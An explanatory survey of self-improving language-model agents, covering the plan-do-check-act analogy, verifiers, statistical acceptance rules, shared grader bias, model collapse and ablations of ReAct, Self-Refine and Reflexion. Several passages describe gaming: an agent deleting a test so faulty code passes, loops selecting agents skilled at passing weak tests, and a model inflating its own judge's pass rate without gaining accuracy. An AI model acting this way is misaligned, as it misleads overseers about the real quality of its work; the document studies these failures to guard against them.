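# Autonomous language-model agents that plan, act, check and improve themselves

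## The plan-do-check-act cycle and how a language-model agent works

A language-model agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. The model selects an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model selects the next action. Organisations use such agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Some agents also work differently after each task because they keep something from it, for example a note, a new tool or altered model weights. Quality managers have used this pattern of acting, checking the outcome and adjusting since the 1950s, under the name plan-do-check-act, or PDCA.

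The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes substantial progress towards agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight. It adds that AI development now routinely uses AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a given text is. Software around it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce sentences, code or commands. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called the model's weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of existing text and a training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The prompt, which is the text the model receives when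 somebody uses it, affects the output but does not change the weights.

Developers usually train the model further before release. In fine-tuning, they continue adjusting its weights on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This method does not require example answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, credit much of the skill of current agents to reinforcement learning in which a program can verify success. That also explains why software engineering, where a computer can check the output and errors surface quickly, is ahead of fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

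Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call a trained model an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory rather than just once. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It sends the model a prompt with the goal, standing instructions and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as to open a file or run a command, the harness executes the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer, the tests pass, or the harness reaches its step limit.

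Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop, and call the tools and memory the "scaffold". Chen, Wang and Qu use "harness" for everything around the model. Their usage is simpler, because all of it is text or code that both people and the agent can read and edit.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds the context of the current task, and the system removes it when the task ends, while long-term memory remains. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" to describe an agent's output. In their usage, an agent "plans" when it produces text that one would associate with planning if a person had written it. They do not claim that the underlying mechanism resembles human thought.

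### Shewhart, Deming and the Japanese cycle

*Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces the plan-do-check-act (PDCA) cycle to *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, a 1939 book by Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shewhart described mass production as specification, production and inspection. He argued that these steps should run in a circle instead of a straight line, so that inspectors' findings inform the next specification. He also matched each step to a part of the scientific method: specifying a product is like stating a hypothesis, producing it is like running an experiment, and inspecting it is like testing the hypothesis.

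W. Edwards Deming, who edited the lectures on which Shewhart based his book, took a version of the idea to Japan in 1950, where he taught an eight-day seminar for the Japanese Union of Scientists and Engineers. According to Moen's *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle*, Deming turned his linear sequence of design, production and sale into a cycle by adding market research and redesign.

How Deming's wheel became plan-do-check-act is less certain. The standard account comes from Masaaki Imai's book *Kaizen*, which credits Japanese executives with recasting the wheel. Imai did not name the executives, and Moen and Norman found nobody who claimed authorship. Imai also matched the wheel's steps to the new cycle rather loosely. He put sales under "check" because sales figures confirm whether customers are satisfied.

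In the Japanese version of the cycle, planning means defining a problem and proposing causes and solutions. Doing means implementing a solution, and checking means evaluating the results. Acting means making the solution the new standard if the results are good, or returning to planning if they are unsatisfactory. The aim was to stop an error from recurring, and managers were to keep revising the standards as they learned more.

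Deming disowned this version. He told audiences that the English word "check" means "to hold back", and in a 1990 letter to Moen he called PDCA a "corruption". His own 1993 cycle uses "study" instead. In 1991 Moen and two co-authors added a prediction to the planning step, so that the study step compares what happened with what the planners expected and why they expected it. A check alone shows only whether one trial worked. In *The History and Evolution of the PDSA Cycle*, Hunter repeats their warning that success in one test is not enough, because people need to predict whether the change will help under the different conditions they will face later.

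### A coding agent repairs a failing test

Suppose a shop's software has a function that turns written prices into numbers. It replaces every comma with a full stop so that it can read prices from a supplier who writes "12,50" for twelve and a half euros. A developer adds a test for the price "1,250.00". The function turns this into "1.250.00", which is not a valid number, so the test crashes. The developer asks a coding agent to make the test pass without breaking anything else.

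| Step | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent reads the error message, the test and the function. The model's output names a cause (this comma separates thousands) and a remedy (delete commas). | The agent reads the new failure. The model's output revises the cause: a comma can mark thousands or decimals. |
| Do | The agent edits the function so that it deletes every comma. | The agent edits the function again. A comma before exactly two final digits becomes a decimal point, and any other comma disappears. |
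| Check | The agent runs all the tests. The new test passes, but the older test for "12,50" fails, because the function now returns 1250. | The agent runs all the tests, and they pass. |
| Act | The harness adds the failure report to the prompt and starts another round. | The stopping rule applies. The agent hands over the repair and ends. |

An agent that ran only the new test would have stopped after round one and left the shop with a supplier's item at a hundred times its correct price. The final function still crashes on "1.250,00", the usual German way to write the larger sum, because no test contains it. The agent's check is only as good as its verifier, meaning whatever is used to judge the result, which here is a short list of prices that a developer happened to write down.

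### Where the analogy fails

The last row of the table is the weakest match. In the Japanese cycle, "act" revises the way people work. The agent revised only its attempt at one task, and the harness discarded the transcript when the task ended. If the developer asks next week for a similar function that reads weights, the agent will start with the same instructions and the same model, and it may well delete the commas again.

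Deming made a similar distinction at a roundtable in 1980. He said his own circle was a plan for management, whereas the other circle was for people who "work on faults encountered at the local level". Most agents work at that local level. Some developers have explicitly based agents on PDCA, but whatever an agent's method is called, what matters is whether anything carries over from one task and changes the next.

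His objection to "check" also applies here, because the basic loop doesn't require the agent to make a prediction. If the agent had recorded before its first edit that commas in this project only ever separate thousands, the failure would have refuted a stated belief about the data. That lesson is worth keeping, and it is much more informative than the failed test alone.

### What a round can change

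In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) distinguish four kinds of change: changes to the current answer, to anything the system keeps for later tasks, to the procedure that proposes changes, and to the standard of success. The second kind divides further, because editing a text file is very different from retraining a model. The shop example can illustrate every case.

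Both edits to the price function are self-correction, meaning that the agent revises an answer or a course of action within one task and keeps nothing afterwards. The shop keeps the repaired code, but the agent is unchanged.

Suppose instead that the agent ends by writing "Prices in this project come in two formats; test both" into its instruction file, or by saving a small program that generates awkward prices for later use. Either is self-modification, a lasting change to the agent's own instructions, memory, tools or code that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The change may not help. For example, the note could mislead the agent in a project with only one format.

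Self-training changes a model's weights using data, tasks or judgments that the model itself produced. For example, the model might generate a thousand small parsing problems and attempt them all, and a training program would then fine-tune it on the attempts that passed. What the model learns is spread across its weights, so nobody can read it like a note.

*Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between these definitions. The system compares the probabilities of the model's two most likely actions. If they are close, which signals uncertainty, the model writes one practice example similar to the current input and is briefly fine-tuned on it. After the model answers, the system restores the original weights. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.48 percentage points across four tool-use benchmarks. The model does train on data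 it generated itself, but the change doesn't carry over to the next input, so the method belongs with self-correction when the question is whether gains build on one another.

A round can also change the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes to the system. If a standing instruction to "record one lesson after every task" produced the note about prices, that instruction is the improver. An agent could rewrite it, perhaps to record a lesson only after a failed prediction and to delete older lessons that the failure contradicts. If later lessons become more useful as a result, the agent has become better at improving itself, which is recursive self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one, so a rewrite that only makes the lessons different does not count as recursive self-improvement.

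Authors use these terms inconsistently. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) describes a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, on which "self-modification" covers any program that alters its own code, even a virus that does so only to disguise itself. The scale places "weak" recursive self-improvement above this, where a system improves its performance within a fixed method and returns diminish. Only the "strong" form improves the system's ability to improve itself, and the paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. Many systems called "recursive" would count as weak on this scale.

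Lastly, a round can change the verifier. The agent could add a test for "1.250,00", which would make the check stricter, or delete the test for "12,50", which would let the faulty function from round one pass. Chen, Wang and Qu base their main distinction on whether such changes are possible. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed external reference. This second category combines two changes that can occur separately. An improver can become better while the tests stay the same, and an outsider can then still measure the gain.

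### The update as a formula

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the change that one task brings about as

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) is the agent before the change, including its language model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps it follows). Many other papers use θ for the weights alone. The trajectory τ (tau) is the record of situations and actions during the task. The feedback r can come from outside, such as a test result, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f is the rule that turns θ, τ and r into a changed agent, θ'. Over a series of tasks the formula becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), so the agent starts each task as it was changed after the previous one.

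In the shop example, τ is the transcript of both rounds, r is the two sets of test results, and f is the instruction to record one lesson. Applying f changes the memory and leaves the model, tools and workflow as they were. If an agent keeps nothing, f(θ, τ, r) = θ, and the next task starts with the same agent however many rounds of self-correction τ contains. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) gives the same formula for systems of several cooperating models. It counts an agent as self-evolving only if the agent changes because of its own experience and the change has a lasting effect on how it behaves, which excludes agents that keep nothing.

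Designers want an f that maximizes the total utility over all tasks, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ). Utility is typically a function of the agent's performance, which the designers judge from τ and r, so errors in the feedback can carry over into the sum. If the tests are weak, the f with the highest total may be one that produces agents skilled at passing weak tests.

The formula also cannot represent a change in f itself, and it takes r as given, regardless of its source. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate symbols for the updater and the evaluator, each with a time index, alongside the system's state. In their version, the updater generates several candidate changes, the evaluator guides the choice among them, and the system commits the chosen one. They do not assume that a committed change is an improvement.

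A practical system may put a gate before that last step. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery whose developers retrain it on its own failures. The deployed version has weights θₖ, and the retrained candidate has weights θ'ₖ. If the candidate passes the gate, θₖ₊₁ = θ'ₖ. Otherwise, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ and the old version keeps running.

### Who approves the change

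Loops also differ in how much people do, and Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three levels. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews every change, as when a developer reads the agent's proposed note and accepts or deletes it. In a human-on-the-loop system, the system selects changes using an automatic signal, such as the result of a test run, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. A closed loop generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

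By their count, almost all the surveyed papers fall in the middle group, and closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators are rare. The count is approximate because keyword rules did much of the sorting and one person made the corrections. It also leaves out AI companies' unpublished internal work. In 2025, Gao and colleagues had described evolution without human intervention as an aspiration, not yet the norm.

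The customer-service system shows how much a "self-improving" loop can depend on people and outside models. The deployed model supplies the conversations it learns from and acts as the teacher during training. But an external model inspects those conversations, attributes each failure to a cause and constructs a repair, while engineers fix faults outside the deployed model. Before release, a candidate has to match the deployed version on a combined score from simulated cases and an inspection of the transcripts. It also has to hold up in a live comparison with the commercial model it is meant to replace, and a person has to approve it. Jiang and colleagues place the system in the human-on-the-loop group and call it self-improving in its weights and training experience, but "not autonomous".

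Approving an agent's actions is different from approving changes to the agent itself. Many harnesses can pause before a risky command until a person allows it, and Reid and colleagues treat such checkpoints as a limit on what the agent may do alone. In the shop example, the developer might inspect both edits to the price function but never look at the instruction file. The developer would then have approved every action but not the lasting change to the agent.

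*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole AI research operation, which can include human researchers, rather than a single agent. In this model, a stronger AI speeds up research, and the research produces a stronger AI after some delay. The loop can be highly closed even with many people working in it, provided that they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

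## What mathematics says about a system that judges its own changes

Most self-modifying agents keep a change because it passed some test. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set a much stricter condition that shows what certainty would require: a program may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Later results show how much a system can conclude from fallible tests instead.

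### A program that proves before it rewrites

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, runs two subroutines. One acts in the world and collects reward. The other searches for possible rewrites of the machine's code and proofs about them. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the code, the environment and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function, but a new utility function must be provably better by the standard of the old one.

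Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that accepting the first provable gain is not short-sighted, even though a much better rewrite might turn up later. Leaving the code alone means continuing to search, so the utility of waiting already includes every better rewrite the search might still find. A proof that switching beats waiting therefore accounts for those rewrites, as well as the further ones the new code would make. The theorem assumes consistent axioms, and "optimal" is relative to those axioms and to the chosen utility function.

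Nobody can run such a machine on practical work. The coding agent in the shop example would need axioms for how suppliers write prices and what developers want. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also shows that some true statements have no proof. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because no proof exists or because finding one would take more time or memory than it has.

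The search is also too slow to be practical. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and it divides its time among them according to a starting weight P(w), which shrinks as the program w gets longer. If w needs f steps, the search needs a number of steps proportional to f/P(w). Schmidhuber calls this the optimal order of complexity, because 1/P(w) is a constant. But with ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a weight of 10⁻²⁰, and a computer that executes a billion steps a second needs over 3,000 years for 10²⁰ steps. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the change.

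Schmidhuber responds to the incompleteness problem by saying that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists. But engineers adopt unproven changes every day because they did well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose half of an agent's attempts are right, and a verifier passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones pass, so 75% of the passed attempts are right. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

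P(right | passed) = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of right attempts before the check, a is the pass rate for right attempts and b is the pass rate for wrong ones. If a equals b, the formula gives p, so the share stays at 50%. A verifier that passes 10% of both kinds therefore doesn't improve the share, even though it rejects 90% of attempts.

The share of attempts that are right to begin with matters just as much. If only one attempt in ten is right, the same verifier passes 9 of the 10 right attempts in every hundred and 27 of the 90 wrong ones, so 25% of what passes is right. An agent proposing changes to itself may well start with a share this low, since good changes are probably rarer than good answers. Retrying doesn't make an answer that passes more likely to be right. If the pass rates stay the same, an agent that retries until something passes ends with a right answer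 75% of the time in the first example, however many attempts it needs.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measure of how much a model can gain by checking its own work. Let f be the model that generates answers and g the model that verifies them; in self-improvement they are the same model. J(f) is the average true utility of the answers, for example the share that are correct. The verifier's scores become weights w, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reweighting f gives a new distribution f[w], in which the probability of answer y to task x is proportional to f(y|x) · w(x,y). The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain:

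gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In the first example the gap is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, provided that half of the attempts are right on every task. Suppose instead that the model always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half. Filtering then changes nothing on any task, so the gap is zero. Of all the passed attempts, 75% are still right, but only because the verifier passes more attempts from the tasks that the model could already do.

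Turning the gap into a better model requires training on the filtered answers, and the trained model may not reproduce them perfectly. If its utility differs from that of the filtered answers by at most ε, then

J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ gap(fₜ, g) − ε

With a gap of 0.25 and an ε of 0.05, the next model is at least 20 percentage points better.

Whether further rounds improve the model depends on the verifier. If it passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in every round, the share of right answers would climb from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%. But if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round of filtering and faithful training, the model produces only answers that the verifier passes. A second round removes nothing, and a quarter of the answers are still wrong.

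Song and colleagues observed a similar stall in practice. The gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capacity. The smallest models they tested had almost no gap from the start, although they gave a fair number of correct answers. When a different model did the checking, the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's. These were base models without fine-tuning and are now old, so the gap may appear at different model sizes today.

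### Useless proposals and rising scores

The calculations so far assume that the pass rates are known. A real loop has only noisy scores from a limited set of tasks, and it uses those scores to choose which changes to keep. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove three propositions about the errors that can result. The first concerns a loop in which no improvement is possible.

The loop scores its starting system and then N proposals on a development set, and it accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current system. Every proposal performs exactly as well as the starting system. Each score is this common true performance plus noise drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

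A proposal is accepted only if its score is the highest so far. By symmetry, proposal number i has the highest of the first i + 1 scores with probability 1/(i + 1). The expected number of acceptances is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1), which is about 4.2 for 99 proposals. If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve), the best of the 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value, and the loop reports this difference as its gain. An audit whose errors average zero for every system would measure an expected gain of zero.

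Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 development tasks, whichever version runs. The standard deviation of its score is then 5 percentage points. After 99 useless proposals, the score will have risen from about 50% to about 62%, in roughly four steps that look like steady progress.

*PACE* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for accepting changes, describes accepting every change that scores higher as repeated testing on noise, and warns that a larger development set only postpones the problem. Under the assumptions of the first proposition, the delay is very long, because four times as many tasks halve the noise and the loop would then need roughly two million proposals to reach the same apparent gain. The warning matters more when the proposer sees the scores or the failed tasks and tailors its next proposal to them, which the independence assumption rules out.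 Real loops can also do better than this model, because two versions of an agent often fail on the same tasks for the same reasons. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept none of the useless changes.

### An acceptance rule for a reused test set

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that allows a loop to keep using the same evaluation tasks. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run is a true improvement on the wider population of tasks. If α is 0.05, the risk that one or more accepted changes are not true improvements is at most 5%.

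The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the evaluation tasks must be a random sample that was not used to build the starting system or the development data. Second, the only information the proposer may receive from the evaluation is which candidate, if any, the rule accepted, not scores or failed tasks. The proposer can use separate development data without restriction.

REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same tasks and counts only those where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these disagreements on average. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, flipped once per disagreement, would land heads at least as many times as the candidate won. For 15 wins in 20 disagreements it is about 0.02, which meets the usual 5% threshold for a single test.

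A loop runs far more than one test, and each candidate depends on what happened earlier. Under the second condition, however, it depends on the evaluation tasks only through the sequence of past decisions. Sun and colleagues can therefore count every sequence that could occur and treat each comparison within each sequence as a separate test. If a loop has K candidates a round and has accepted p changes before round t, there are C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance. Each comparison receives the error allowance

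δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

The allowances for all rounds, sequences and candidates add up to at most α. Part of δ goes to the coin test and the rest to a lower bound on the gain.

The allowance shrinks quickly. With an α of 0.05, eight candidates a round and an even split of δ, the p-value in round one must not exceed about 0.0008, so a candidate with 20 disagreements needs 18 wins. In round 50, after three acceptances, the limit is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a candidate needs at least 48 disagreements even if it wins them all. Small benchmarks are nearly useless under this rule. If a candidate differs from the current system on ten tasks out of 100 and wins all ten, REUSE rejects it even in the first round. For larger sets, the smallest improvement that the rule reliably detects is about √(2d · ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of disagreements.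 With 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, that is 2.7 percentage points in round one and 5.7 in round 50 after three acceptances.

In a live test, a small language model proposed up to eight changes a round to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues ran 30 repetitions and audited every accepted change on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 2,000 evaluation examples, three of the rules did as follows:

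| Acceptance rule | Audited gain (points) | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive gain wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Error allowance split equally over all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The benefit of REUSE was a short record of changes that had all helped. Its final classifier was no better than the one from the greedy rule, which takes the highest score. The greedy rule's score overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, so this loop was very different from the one in the first proposition, and most of the winning proposals were real improvements. The equal split also avoided false acceptances, and with 10,000 examples its gain was close to that of REUSE, at 6.90 points against 7.19. The experiment therefore supports strict acceptance rules in general more than it supports counting decision sequences.

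### A bias that two graders share

REUSE can certify that an average score has risen, but the score may be wrong. Suppose a language model grades answers and gives long ones higher scores than they deserve. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will tend to produce longer answers, and an audit on fresh tasks will not reveal the error if its grader has the same bias.

The second proposition of Chen, Zhu and Zheng puts a size on the problem. They split the development judge's error into a systematic bias b and random noise. The audit's error is λb plus a remainder that averages zero for any system the loop could select. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures how far the two graders share the bias: it is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way. Then

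expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ · (expected rise in b)

If the true gain is 2 points and the bias has risen by 10, an audit with λ = 0.5 measures a gain of 7 points on average, while an audit by the same judge measures 12. The distortion can also build up with each accepted change. If every acceptance raises the bias by at least one point and nothing lowers it, four acceptances add at least four points to the gain measured by the same judge.

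Choosing a grader from another company does not guarantee that λ is zero. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against hidden reference answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers.

Measuring λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the property directly or a fixed set of labelled answers. Open-ended writing may have no such reference. If a loop edits its own judge, scores from different rounds are also no longer on the same scale, and the curve can rise just because the judge has become more lenient.

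### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Even a perfect audit of the final system would not show whether the improver got better. In most loops that edit their own improver, the improver and the rest of the system change together, so a larger gain in a later round could come from a better improver or from the changed system it works on.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, perhaps because B is one small repair away from working. A run shows the earlier improver at A and the later one at B:

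| Starting system | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (not observed) |
| B | 0.8 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The observed gains differ by 0.7, although the improvers are equally good. If the later improver would instead have gained 0.6 from A and the earlier one only 0.2 from B, the later improver would be much better, but the run would show the same gains.

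The third proposition generalises the example. It assumes that the improver is a separate component that could work on any system, and that the system's state fully determines which improver is present. Under these assumptions, any set of observed runs is equally compatible with the choice of improver making no difference, so more runs of the same kind cannot show whether it matters. Random updates or different histories can sometimes pair the same system with two different improvers, which weakens the second assumption, but loops that edit their improver only through their own retained changes nearly satisfy it.

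Researchers can fill in the missing cells with a swap test, in which they run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system with the same budget, then audit what each produces. The starting systems must be identical except for the improver. Matching their scores is not enough, since A and B also have the same score. The result holds for that one starting system, or for the average over a set of systems that the researchers specify in advance. To claim that the improver is getting better at an increasing rate, they would have to repeat the swap test over several stages and find growing differences.

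A more common experiment compares a full run in which the improver may change with one in which it stays fixed. This measures whether allowing changes gives better results over the run, but it does not isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs soon have different systems to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 4 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver had compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting points and with the same budget.

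### Models that learn from their own samples

A loop can also deteriorate without any judge if each model trains only on the output of the one before. Researchers call this model collapse. In a simple example, each model is a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance are calculated from n points drawn from the previous model. A sample's mean is at the center of that sample, so on average the points lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. If the variance is calculated as the average squared distance from the sample mean, its expected value is (n−1)/n times the true variance. After k rounds, the expected variance is ((n−1)/n)ᵏ times the original. With 100 points per round and 50 rounds, this factor is 0.99⁵⁰, so on average about 60% of the original variance is left.

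Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still tends to zero, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. If the variance grows by half in one round and shrinks by half in the next, the average factor is 1, but only 75% of the variance remains. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance of a typical run shrinks.

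In these simple cases, the standard deviation approaches zero over roughly n rounds, so collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that only learns how often each word occurs. A word missing from one round's sample can never return. A word that occurs ten times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds, but for a word that occurs once, the guaranteed minimum is below 10%.

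Shumailov and colleagues had described this loss of rare cases in 2023 and again in *Nature* in 2024. Suresh and colleagues adopt their setup, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that data usually accumulate. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. The error on test text rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each round's output to them.

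Gerstgrasser and colleagues also have a proof for linear models. If each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the new data is added to the earlier data instead, round i adds an error proportional to 1/i², so the total stays bounded however long the loop runs. The size of the dataset does not explain the difference, because when they let a purely synthetic dataset grow at the same pace, the models still got worse, only more slowly.

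Keeping the original data limits the damage but does not remove it, since even a bounded error can be larger than with real data alone. With image models, the error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Part of the dispute is about terminology, because researchers define collapse in different ways, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes.

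Self-training loops usually filter the model's output before training on it. A filter that uses outside evidence, such as a test run, adds information the model did not have, but it may not preserve variety. Song and colleagues found that the effective diversity of a model's answers declined over repeated rounds of filtering and training.

### From idealised loops to real ones

Chen, Zhu and Zheng state that their propositions do not show that current loops fail. Only experiments on a particular system can measure how often the agent's proposals are useful, how strongly its scoring errors are correlated and how much bias two graders share. Worst-case theory can also be too pessimistic. Sun and colleagues point to studies of reused benchmarks that often found less overfitting than the theory allows.

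The guarantees can fail without anyone noticing. If a model's pretraining data included the benchmark, the evaluation tasks are no longer independent of the starting system. If an agent has access to the files that contain those tasks, it can learn more than the accept-or-reject decision. REUSE would produce the same certificate in either case, because its calculation assumes that the tasks are independent of the starting system and that the agent learns only the decision.

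The proofs about acceptance and audits also assume a fixed population of tasks, whereas people tend to give a better agent harder work. The proofs track only a single average, and Sun and colleagues leave the extension to safety and cost for future research. Without that extension, a change that helps an agent finish more tasks but makes it delete a customer's files once in every thousand tasks could be certified as an improvement.

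## Controlled tests of planning and checking within one task

Researchers find out which steps of a loop matter by removing one and running the loop again, an experiment called an ablation. Much of the early evidence on language-model agents comes from ablations of ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion, three self-correction methods from 2022 and 2023. These methods have stayed in use longer than the models researchers first tested them on. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion.

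### ReAct: reasoning between actions

In 2022, language models that wrote out their reasoning usually did so without tools, while agents with tools mostly acted without writing out their reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At each turn the model could produce an action, which the harness executed, or a "thought", which was added to the text the model read next. The model could use a thought to split the goal into parts, record progress or guess where to look. The main experiments used Google's PaLM with no extra training for this. Its prompt contained up to six worked examples in which a person had written out the thoughts, actions and results.

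Yao and colleagues tested the effect of the agent's thoughts by deleting them from the examples in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated house, such as examining a mug under a desk lamp, the agent completed 71% of 134 games with the best of six prompts that included thoughts, and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products, thoughts raised the success rate from 30% to 40%, compared with 60% for expert shoppers. The gain does not seem to come from extra text alone, because the best ALFWorld result was 53% when the thoughts merely restated what the agent could see and what it still had to do.

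The benefit was much smaller for questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% of them correctly, compared with 25.7% for actions alone and 29.4% for reasoning without tools. Yao and colleagues inspected a sample of wrong answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's, which often occurred because the model kept repeating a step or a search returned nothing useful.

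*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could make the agent perform worse. Yao and colleagues used the same examples with and without thoughts, so resemblance alone cannot account for the gap they measured. The 2024 results are still a good reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to chores unlike those in the prompt.

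### Self-Refine: criticising a draft

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three separate prompts to write a draft, criticize it in specific terms, and revise it in light of the criticism. The harness repeats the last two steps up to four times and keeps the earlier drafts and comments in the prompt.

The gains depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, the preference score for replies in a conversation rose from 25% for first drafts to 75% for refined ones. The share of programs the model sped up rose from 27% to 36%. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. Feedback from ChatGPT, an older model, was that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers. The gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong.

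Madaan and colleagues also varied the criticism. When rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43% with specific criticism, 31% with generic criticism and 0% with none. The scores for making programs faster were much closer, at 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%. Of the 35 failures examined in programming and mathematics, nearly all came from criticism that located the error wrongly or suggested an unsuitable repair, and few came from the model misapplying a good suggestion.

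A further comparison tested whether several independent drafts could do as well as refinement. People preferred one refined output to all four unrefined drafts. This is a demanding test, although three rounds of refinement take seven calls to the model and four drafts take only four. GPT-4 judged some of the other results, and it agreed with people in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Its scores could include a bias shared by the model that wrote the outputs.

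### Reflexion: lessons for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. The agent attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short lesson based on the transcript and the score. The harness then resets the task and adds the lesson to the prompt before the next attempt. It usually keeps only the last one to three lessons.

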